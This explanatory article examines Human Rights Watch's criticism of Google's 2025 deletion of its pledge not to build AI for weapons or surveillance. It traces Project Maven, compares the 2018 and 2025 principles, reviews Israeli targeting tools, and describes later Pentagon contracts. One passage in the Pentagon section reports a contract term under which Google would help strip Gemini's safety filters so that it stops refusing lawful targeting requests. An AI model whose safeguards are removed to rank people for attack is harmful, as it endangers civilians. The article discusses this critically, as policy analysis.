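# Human Rights Watch's response to Google's 2025 removal of its AI weapons pledge

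## What had Google promised, and what did it delete?

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles, the public statement of how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. The new version left out a list of uses that Google had promised in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Two days later Human Rights Watch (HRW), a New York-based non-governmental organisation that investigates human rights abuses around the world, published a short dispatch, *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025). HRW called the change "deeply concerning" and argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law.

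### Project Maven and the staff protest

The 2018 promise came out of a dispute about drone footage. By 2017 the US military had more aerial video than its analysts could watch. That April, Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. The team's first task, set out in Work's memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), was to provide software for the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would detect objects in drone video, classify them and alert an analyst.

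Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, described the plan at a technology conference, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The software would start with 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would assist the human operator. But Cukor also said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is hard to reconcile with Google's later description of the job.

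Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March 2018. Google executives played the contract down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

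In April some 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the Pentagon project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had told staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". They also rejected the argument that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon justified Google's involvement.

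By 1 June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen employees had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). More than 700 academics had signed a separate letter. That day Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek another. The Intercept noted that Google had still not ruled out other military AI contracts.

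### The 2018 pledge

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. The post set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, which Pichai called "concrete standards" and not "theoretical concepts". It then listed four entries under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". This list is the 2018 pledge, and each entry had a qualifier that matters for judging what Google later gave up.

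The first entry covered technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would add safety constraints. The entry therefore left Google to weigh the benefits against the risks itself, and was never a red line that ruled out a use in advance whatever its benefits.

The second entry, on weapons, came much closer to a red line, because it made no allowance for benefits. It was limited to weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. A general cloud service that an army uses would fall outside that description, since injury is not its main purpose. But the words "implementation" and "directly facilitate" could cover ordinary software that someone builds into a weapon. Google defined none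 of these terms. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, objected the same day that nobody could tell which weapons the clause meant.

The third entry covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and Google did not name the norms. HRW's dispatch describes the old principles as ruling out AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, which is broader than the clause Google wrote. The fourth entry excluded technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Because this test also depended on purpose, a lawful product that a customer used unlawfully would not obviously have broken the promise.

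Directly below the list, Pichai wrote that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. The same day, Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that Google would not work on AI for "weaponized systems" or take on follow-on Maven contracts, but would continue many other kinds of government work. Greene added that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology.

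The employees had asked for a permanent ban on warfare technology that would also bind contractors. Google instead published a qualified list and, in the same post, announced its "willingness to adapt" its approach. The principles did affect at least one large piece of business. In October 2018, Google withdrew its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and cited the principles as a reason, as Detrick (2018) reported in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*. That contract was for storing government data rather than for weapons.

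The list lasted more than six years. The May 2024 edition of Google's *AI Principles* has the four entries word for word, followed by a note that "this list may evolve". The list was still online on 30 January 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited in TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance*, but was gone five days later.

### The 2025 text

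The new version of Google's *AI Principles* replaces the seven objectives and four exclusions with three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". Each tenet has a few bullet points, and two in total partly overlap with the old list. The table compares the old and new wording.

| Subject | Google, June 2018 | Google, February 2025 |
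|---|---|---|
| Harm | Will not pursue technologies "likely to cause overall harm"; where the risk is material, will proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Will develop and deploy AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | Will not pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Nothing |
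| Surveillance | Will not pursue technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing specific; a general aim of "promoting privacy and security" |
| International law and human rights | Will not pursue technologies "whose purpose contravenes" widely accepted principles of either | Will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to "align with" those principles, and with user goals and social responsibility |
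| Other military work | Will continue, in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue | Nothing |

Google's 2018 principles already contained the balancing test in the first row. The first of their seven objectives committed Google to proceed where it believed that likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and the 2025 wording is nearly the same. The 2018 principles also listed some categories to which the test did not apply. In 2025 Google kept the test and dropped those categories.

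If an air force asked Google to train the model that steers a missile to its target, the second entry in the 2018 pledge would rule the work out, however much good the missile might do. Under the 2025 text, Google would have to decide whether the benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and helping a democracy defend itself would count as a benefit. Google might still refuse, but employees and outside critics could no longer tell from the text alone whether it would.

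Google kept the reference to international law but weakened it. In 2018, Google ruled out any technology whose purpose was contrary to international law. Under the 2025 version, Google's oversight and due diligence should align with principles of international law, which are listed beside the user's goals, and Google does not state what happens when a project fails to align. The blog post announcing the change is a little firmer because it promises work that will "stay consistent with" principles of international law, but Google's AI principles do not include that phrase.

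The new text's three tenets were still on Google's *Our AI Principles* page in December 2025. In its February *Progress Report* (2026), Google says the tenets guide the expert reviews it holds before launching AI products.

### Google's reasons

Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a post of 4 February 2025 by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Most of the post covers other topics, including an annual progress report and a revised framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. The section on the AI Principles gives four reasons for updating them.

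The first reason Manyika and Hassabis give is that AI has gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, as pervasive as mobile phones. The second is that the G7 group of large democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and individual governments have produced shared frameworks that did not exist in 2018. The third is "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. The fourth is that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share values such as freedom and respect for human rights should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

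The first two reasons explain a rewrite better than they explain this deletion. The 2018 pledge sorted projects by use, and a company can still forbid some uses of a technology that has many. Manyika and Hassabis themselves mention that Google's product terms contain prohibitions. Arguably, a promise about end uses is harder to keep when a company sells general-purpose tools, because it cannot know what every customer does with them. Greene said something close to this in 2018, but Manyika and Hassabis do not make the argument. They also cite nothing about weapons or surveillance in the shared frameworks that might replace the deleted entries.

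The reasons about competition and national security bear more directly on the deletion. If democracies need their technology companies' help to stay ahead of rivals, a flat refusal to work on weapons is an obstacle. Yet Manyika and Hassabis never state that conclusion. Their post does not use the word "weapons" or mention that Google had removed a list of excluded uses, so a reader who did not already know the 2018 text could not have learned of the change from it. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to this same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Pichai's original post is still online with the four entries intact, under a one-line note from 4 February 2025 that Google has "made updates".

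AFP also noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended the inauguration of President Donald Trump, who quickly rescinded former president Joe Biden's order mandating AI safety practices. Google did not give either event as a reason.

### The law and the weapons in question

Google appeals to international law and human rights in both versions of its principles but doesn't spell out their content in either. Two bodies of law are relevant. One is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains that it governs how the parties fight, regardless of who started the war or why. Its central rule, distinction, allows armed forces to attack the other side's forces and military objects but not civilians. Another rule forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight, such as soldiers who have surrendered. The International Committee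 of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these rules, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that the law applies to every means of warfare, including AI.

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect people's rights, including the rights to life and privacy, in peace and war. A police force that tracks a city's residents by camera in peacetime is subject to human rights law but not the laws of war, while an army that picks targets from drone footage in a war is subject to both. Both bodies of law primarily bind states. By writing them into its principles, Google chose to measure itself against rules that governments had made mostly for themselves.

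The weapons clause raises a different question, which is how directly software must be involved in an attack for the clause to cover it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition that the ICRC and many states share. It need not involve modern AI. Some air-defence systems have long had autonomous modes that run on simple fixed rules, as the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out. A targeting support tool suggests or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Specialists call such tools AI-enabled decision support systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compares their risks with those of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. For about a decade diplomats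 mostly discussed autonomous weapons. Since 2023, SIPRI finds, their attention has widened to other military uses of AI, and reports from the wars in Gaza and Ukraine have drawn particular attention to support tools.

Whether software is part of an autonomous weapon or a support tool depends on how people use it, since the same target-recognition program can steer a weapon or advise an officer. The 2018 pledge would clearly have ruled out an AI model built to run an autonomous weapon against people. Whether it ruled out a support tool depended on the words "directly facilitate". Software that ranks people for attack seems to fit those words, but software that finds vehicles in hours of video may not. Maven was the second kind, and Google maintained throughout that it was non-offensive. Greene nonetheless ruled out follow-on Maven contracts on the day the principles appeared, without saying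 whether such a contract would have broken them.

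## What did Human Rights Watch argue, and how well do its arguments hold?

HRW made its case in fewer than 400 words, and Anna Bacciarelli, its senior AI researcher, added a few remarks in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. HRW criticizes the wording of Google's new principles, warns of the dangers of military AI, and objects to leaving such promises to companies. Some of its arguments rely on a loose reading of what Google wrote.

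### HRW's reading of the documents

HRW writes that the old principles barred AI "for use in weapons". That phrase comes from the end of Google's 2018 post, where Pichai described what the company was doing at the time. The actual promise, listed earlier in the post, was narrower. Someone who read only HRW's dispatch would think Google had ruled out every use of its AI in weapons, including an arms maker's use of an off-the-shelf image-recognition service.

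The phrase "primary purpose", which HRW applies to surveillance, also comes from outside the pledge. The seventh objective in the 2018 post lists it as one of several factors Google would consider when judging likely uses. HRW also wrongly counts the "overall harm" entry among Google's red lines.

HRW's headline, "Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons", goes further than the evidence. Google did not announce this; HRW inferred it from the deletion and from a sentence in Google's blog post about AI that "supports national security", a phrase that also covers the cybersecurity work Google was already willing to do in 2018. The deletion does show that Google no longer rules weapons out. Some news coverage was even less precise. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) said the deleted section "prohibited military use", which it never did.

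These slips make the old pledge look stronger than it was, but Google still dropped a ban on some weapons work without adopting another.

### Prohibitions and case-by-case judgement

HRW's first complaint is that Google says its products will "align with" human rights "without explaining how". This is a little unfair, because Google's sentence names human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms as the means. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), announced in the same blog post, also describes how the company governs, measures and manages AI risks, using a framework from the US standards agency NIST. But all of this is procedure. If an interior ministry asked Google for software that identifies people at demonstrations from street cameras, a reviewer who found that this violated international norms would have had to reject the project under the 2018 text. Under the 2025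 text, the reviewer could make the same finding and still not know whether to refuse, add safeguards or go ahead. The reviewer must also align the product with "user goals", which in this case means identifying the demonstrators.

HRW then argues that "sometimes, it's simply too risky to use AI", because people are still discovering what these technologies do. The dispatch doesn't specify which uses are too risky, but similar reasoning is applied to other dangerous technologies. When a project's risks are hard to estimate and mistakes kill people, it may be safer to rule out a whole category of projects than to rely on judging each one.

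A company that weighs each case itself also stands to gain a contract by saying yes. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google's AI laboratory, argues that a real principle has to bind a company before a case comes up, so that nobody can reason their way around it once the benefits look tempting.

Hassabis rejects the idea that Google gave up anything important. Ten days after the deletion, he told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed," and added that benefits must still "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview from later in 2025, he said this weighing had always been the fundamental thing about the principles. His account leaves out the weapons pledge, to which that test did not apply.

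Still, a balancing test can lead Google to refuse a project. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The review seems to have worked, but because Google attributed its withdrawal to resources, outsiders can learn little from it about what the company will refuse next time.

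A better objection to HRW is that a flat ban is poorly suited to general-purpose models. The same language model can summarise maintenance reports for an air force and intelligence reports for the people choosing its targets. A ban broad enough to stop the second use could also stop the first. In its 2025 post, Google says it will consider whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology, and the 2018 principles listed a similar factor. The distinction is sensible, but it is a reason to narrow the ban rather than drop it. While still at Google, Turner drafted a narrower ban that would have kept the company's AI out of systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. The draft exempted defences against incoming munitions.

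Workers told TIME in 2024 that, for privacy reasons, Google could see little of what government customers did on its cloud. This is a problem both for banning uses and for weighing their benefits and risks. Google can't weigh the benefits and risks of a use it doesn't know about. A ban that nobody can monitor is also weak, but Google can at least write it into a contract and refuse customers who won't sign.

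### Voluntary promises and enforceable law

HRW's main argument is that a company can undo a voluntary promise on its own. Google made the 2018 pledge and withdrew it without needing any court, regulator or customer to agree. Bacciarelli called the decision "unilateral" and told the BBC that it showed "why voluntary principles are not an adequate substitute for regulation and binding law". The episode is strong evidence that a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

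A law would not necessarily do the same job as the pledge. Governments can repeal laws too, although repeal usually takes a public process, and the law binds everyone until that process ends. A bigger problem is that the states that write the laws also buy the weapons. International humanitarian law allows armies to attack enemy fighters, so it allows many weapons that the 2018 pledge excluded. A company could build missile guidance systems without breaking that law. HRW is right that existing human rights law applies to AI and that regulation can help put it into practice. But to replace Google's pledge, a government would have to ban its own companies from some lawful military work, and HRW doesn't explain in its dispatch why a government would do that.

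A voluntary commitment may also have more legal force than HRW acknowledges. In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), the complaint concerns a support request sent from an Israeli military email address in July 2024. The sender wanted Google's Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video more reliably, and Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests. The former employee argues that this help contradicted the AI Principles, which Google had included in its federal filings, and that Google had therefore misled investors.

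Google denies breaking its principles. It says that it gave standard help-desk information and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the Post found that one Google video service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would cover about 22 more hours of footage. However, anyone can file such a complaint, and the regulator need not investigate.

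The case is relevant to HRW's concession in the dispatch that it is "not clear to what extent Google was following" its old principles. If Google wasn't following them, the deletion changed less in practice than HRW's tone suggests. But the need for outside enforcement would then be greater, because for years the public had no way to check whether Google was complying.

### What the principles gave to staff

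HRW adds that Google workers "were at least able to cite" the old principles when they objected to a project. Some did so in May 2024, when nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter saying that any involvement with the military went against the company's AI Principles. They asked the laboratory's leaders to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users, and to set up a body to keep such users out. TIME reported that three months later Google had done none of this. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, did tell staff at a meeting that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance.

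The comparison with 2018 is awkward for HRW because the employees who ended Google's work on Maven had no AI Principles to cite. Google wrote them in response to that protest. The DeepMind staff had a written pledge but got only a verbal assurance. Employees' bargaining power probably mattered more than the wording of any pledge. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer who had resigned over Maven blames layoffs for weakening staff since then, and says that Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists people had used to organise.

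Employees still appealed to Google's stated values after it deleted the pledge. One DeepMind employee told Fortune (2026) that a new union campaign might make leaders stand up for what they had "publicly endorsed as our values and principles". But "values" give employees a vaguer standard to hold managers to than a sentence about weapons does, so HRW's modest claim holds.

### The evidence on military AI

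In the dispatch, Human Rights Watch states that armies' reliance on "incomplete or faulty data and flawed calculations" puts civilians at greater risk, but gives no details. In work published about five months earlier, Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, drawing on officials' public statements, media reports, and interviews with experts and journalists. It also found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website.

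| Tool | What it does | Main faults, according to HRW |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuation monitor | Uses mobile phone locations to map how far residents have left each of 620 blocks | Phone masts give only rough positions; power cuts make this worse; the leaked data matched a ten-year-old census |
| Lavender | Scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group | Relies on guesswork from biased and incomplete data; nobody can check how it reaches a score |
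| The Gospel | Lists buildings and other structures to attack | Nobody can check its results; the lists reportedly include civilian buildings chosen for the shock of destroying them |
| Where's Daddy? | Alerts operators when a marked person enters a place, often a family home | A phone is a poor stand-in for a person, since people in war zones change phones and numbers |

Lavender shows most clearly how bad data can lead a military to target the wrong person. HRW bases its account partly on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer, which it believes describes either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The software looks for features shared by people the military already suspects, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. A 2021 book by the head of the same intelligence unit suggests that such features might include belonging to a chat group with a suspect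 or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee their homes also change phones or addresses repeatedly. Officers then set the score above which a person can become a target. If software like this scored a million civilians and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would list 10,000 civilians as potential targets.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist, only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must verify each target independently. That is hard to reconcile with the officer's presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". HRW accepts that people make the decision to attack and that none of the four tools is an autonomous weapon, but it worries that people under pressure trust a computer's output too readily. Israeli officers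 have said that such tools produce as many targets in days as once took a year, which leaves less time to check each one.

HRW could not establish when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. According to an HRW news release, the group sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and got no answer. So the study gives good reasons to think the tools are dangerous, but not enough evidence to attribute particular deaths to them. The release called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had unlawfully contributed to civilian deaths. The study also doesn't compare the tools with targeting by people alone, who work from faulty information too.

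The study is evidence about military tools in general. It covers one army in one war, and HRW does not show that Google built any of the four tools. Two of them, the evacuation monitor and Where's Daddy?, may not use machine learning. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) lists similar concerns about targeting in Gaza but notes that most military AI does routine work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Its list also includes a high tolerance for civilian casualties, which is a policy set by people that better software wouldn't change.

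### Who is responsible for a mistake?

HRW also says that these tools "complicate accountability" for battlefield decisions. For example, the evacuation monitor might show a block as almost empty, and a commander might then approve an air strike that kills two families who had stayed behind and whose phones were dead.

Each party can blame someone else's step. The developer built a map based on phone counts and told the army that its figures were estimates. The data supplier provided phone records that correctly showed few phones in the block, and a census that was accurate when it was taken. The analyst read the map as trained and reported that the civilians had gone. The commander asked about civilians before the strike and got an answer.

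The law does assign responsibility for the deaths. The state is responsible for what its forces do. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and a commander who knew that the power was out should have asked how the map counted people without working phones. But to convict an individual of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge, and everyone in this chain made an honest mistake. A private developer is even less likely to be liable, because the usual international test for aiding a crime is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect, and a software company often doesn't know what its customer is doing.

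Machine learning makes it harder to trace responsibility for mistakes. If Lavender gives a civilian a high score, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the original list of suspects, the phone records or the officers' threshold. But software can also log who saw what and when, which might give investigators better evidence than an officer's memory, provided the army keeps the logs and hands them over. HRW's word "complicate" is therefore a roughly accurate description of the effect on accountability.

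### The race to the bottom

HRW notes that Google's executives cite a global competition for AI leadership, and says their approach "appears destined to result in a race to the bottom". It doesn't explain how this would happen. Suppose two companies could each supply an army, and both would prefer to limit how the army uses their software. If only one insists on limits, the army buys from the other, and the careful company loses the sale without preventing the work. Both therefore drop their limits and end up with looser terms than either wanted.

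Some evidence of this pressure inside Google dates from well before the deletion. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, one employee warned colleagues that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google didn't approve its requests for more AI capacity, according to an internal document described by The Washington Post. Customers can also drive the race. Nolan reports that by May 2026 several of Google's rivals had accepted Pentagon terms allowing "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused, which suggests that "destined" is too strong, but the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a penalty that suggests why few companies would follow its example.

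Hassabis accepts much of HRW's premise. He told Axios (2025) that February that AI becomes harder to keep safe as it becomes more of a race, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. HRW and Google draw opposite conclusions from this. If one company's restraint merely hands the work to a rival, Google can argue that its pledge lost it business without protecting anyone, while HRW can argue that the rules must therefore bind every company. HRW's argument is the stronger one for companies under one government. Its position is weaker between rival governments, because an American law would not restrain a Chinese supplier, and the dispatch does not address this problem.

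### The UN Guiding Principles

HRW ends by pointing to an outside standard, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to every company, whatever its size or industry. Under them, a company should adopt a human rights policy, approved at its most senior level. It should investigate how its business might harm people, consult those affected, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it publicly. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help to put that right. In armed conflict, it should also respect the standards of humanitarian law.

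The Guiding Principles also cover harm done by a customer. Under them, if an army used Google's software in unlawful attacks, Google should use whatever leverage it had to stop the attacks. If it had none and couldn't get any, it should consider ending the relationship. *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), a later report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, calls for heightened checks where there is fighting.

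The Guiding Principles set a more demanding test than the one Google now sets itself. They say that a company's good works do "not offset a failure to respect human rights" elsewhere in its operations. Google's test is whether overall benefits substantially outweigh risks, which on its face would let a large enough benefit to some people justify harm to others. Google's commitment to due diligence could bring its test closer to the Principles, but only if its reviewers treated a serious abuse as a reason to stop, whatever the benefits.

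However, the Guiding Principles would not bring back the weapons ban. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains how arms companies should apply the Principles, which implies that a company can make weapons and still comply. The Principles' advantage over the 2018 pledge is that Google can't delete them, but they create no new obligations in international law. HRW therefore ends its case for enforceable law with a standard that nobody can enforce directly.

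## How did others respond, and what did Google do next?

### The critics of February 2025

Other critics responded within days. They largely agreed with HRW about what was wrong with the new principles but asked Google for different things.

Amnesty International made the firmest demand in *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), published the same day as HRW's dispatch. Matt Mahmoudi, Amnesty's adviser on AI and human rights, wanted Google to "urgently reverse" the change and promise again not to develop or sell systems that could enable serious human rights violations. He also called on states to pass binding rules. HRW had written about military AI in general terms, but Mahmoudi named products that Google was now free to sell, including tools for mass surveillance, software that generates targets, and drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", which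 are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern even if nobody knows who they are.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, treated the change as a broken promise. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC complained of "vague language" and said Google should honour its earlier commitments and put preventing harm before profit.

New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights responded more mildly. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), it called the new wording "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". Its main concern was surveillance, such as China's tracking of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang and Russia's use of facial recognition to arrest protesters. But it found Google's wish to stay competitive "understandable" and did not ask for the old text back. It asked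 Google to justify the change and to detail the safeguards that would keep the company within human rights and humanitarian law.

HRW's complaints about vague wording and danger to civilians were therefore typical. Unlike Amnesty and EPIC, HRW did not ask Google to restore the pledge. This is consistent with its main argument, since Google could delete a restored pledge as easily as it deleted the first. Amnesty's position is more practical, though, because a treaty or statute takes years to pass, and a company's promise can do some good in the meantime even if nobody can enforce it.

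Some of the critics had worked at Google. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, criticised it in 2025 for "reversing its stance on military AI applications", as Turner notes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Current employees were also alarmed, according to Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons*, but there was no staff campaign in February 2025 on the scale of the one against Maven.

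### The case for the change

Hassabis gave Axios a fuller defence than the one in Google's blog post. He said that large language models were no longer in the hands of a few companies and that much of the technology was "commoditized". He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited" to do so.

These two arguments conflict. If good models are a commodity, the Pentagon can buy one elsewhere, so democracies lose little when Google refuses. If only Google can help, its refusal would matter, but it could also insist on limits because the Pentagon would have no other supplier.

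Hassabis defended the removal of the weapons clause by giving defence against cyber and biological attacks that use AI as an example of useful work, which the 2018 pledge did not prohibit. He did not name any weapon that he wanted Google to help build. He also told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although "some countries are building them", and that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the trade-offs.

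Two days after the deletion, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told a conference for military veterans' start-ups, "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance," according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is 'very glad' Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, published in the newsletter of Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens have a responsibility to support the people who risk their lives to protect them. It added that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away", and that defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir had stepped in while Google stayed out.

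The history of Maven supports that last point. Employee protests in 2018 led Google to leave the project. Palantir took over Google's work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

The duty to help democracies defend themselves is a reason for Google to do some military work, but not to do whatever the customer wants. Turner points out that even if the free world will lose unless the United States adopts autonomous weapons, Google could still supply its technology for some uses and refuse others by contract. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter concedes that no widely accepted global framework governs AI in combat, which is close to HRW's reason for wanting one.

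### The Pentagon agreements

Five months after Google deleted the pledge, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO (2025) announced that each contract was worth up to $200 million and would pay for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Google described its share of the work in terms of efficiency across "enterprise systems".

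The contracts themselves describe a more military purpose. The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

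The documents show what Google agreed to explore, but not that its engineers built a targeting tool. Anthropic signed one of the same contracts and later refused the Pentagon's broader terms, so a company could evidently sign in 2025 and still hold to some limits.

Google took a larger step on 27 April 2026, when it amended its contract with the Pentagon to allow the use of Gemini, its family of AI models, for classified work. The full terms are secret. Officials confirmed some of them to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026) and the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Other terms come only from The Information, the technology news site that broke the story. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) attributes that account to an anonymous source inside Google.

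| Reported term | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Google amended its contract and gives the Pentagon API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Gemini | A Google spokesperson, to Bloomberg |
| The Pentagon may use the models for classified work | A Pentagon official, to Bloomberg |
| The Pentagon may use them for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information; a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner |
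| The AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control | The anonymous source; Google has stated the same view publicly, but as its own position and not as a contract term |
| Google has no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations | The anonymous source |
| Google must help to change its safety settings and filters when the government asks | Press reports with no named source |

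No contract document has confirmed or contradicted the last three rows. In September 2026, Biddle reported that the government had handed over OpenAI's contract for classified networks but not yet Google's.

If the reports are accurate, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are very weak. Experts told Nolan that the phrase "should not be used for" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, explained that if Gemini refused to rank a list of named people for attack, the clause about filters would require Google to help remove the safeguard that caused the refusal, provided the ranking was lawful and the Pentagon wanted it. Bullock thought OpenAI had at least obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though other parts of its contract might undermine that guarantee.

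The limits would be narrow even if the Pentagon obeyed them. They cover only "domestic" surveillance and so do not protect people abroad, whereas the 2018 pledge covered surveillance that violated international norms, wherever it took place. They permit autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, but the reported terms do not define "appropriate". They also do not restrict weapons that people operate, whereas the 2018 pledge ruled out those whose main purpose was to injure people.

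Google told the Washington Examiner that it remained "committed" to the consensus against these two uses. In effect, this is a new voluntary commitment, narrower than the one Google deleted and just as easy to withdraw. Google also emphasised uses such as logistics, translation and fleet maintenance, none of which requires permission for every lawful purpose.

It is less clear that the old pledge would have prevented the deal. Gemini is a general-purpose product, and Google could have argued that selling access to it was no different from selling cloud storage. But a licence for any lawful purpose includes building Gemini into a weapon or using it to choose targets, and Google's reviewers would have had a strong reason to insist on exceptions, based on the pledge's words "implementation" and "directly facilitate".

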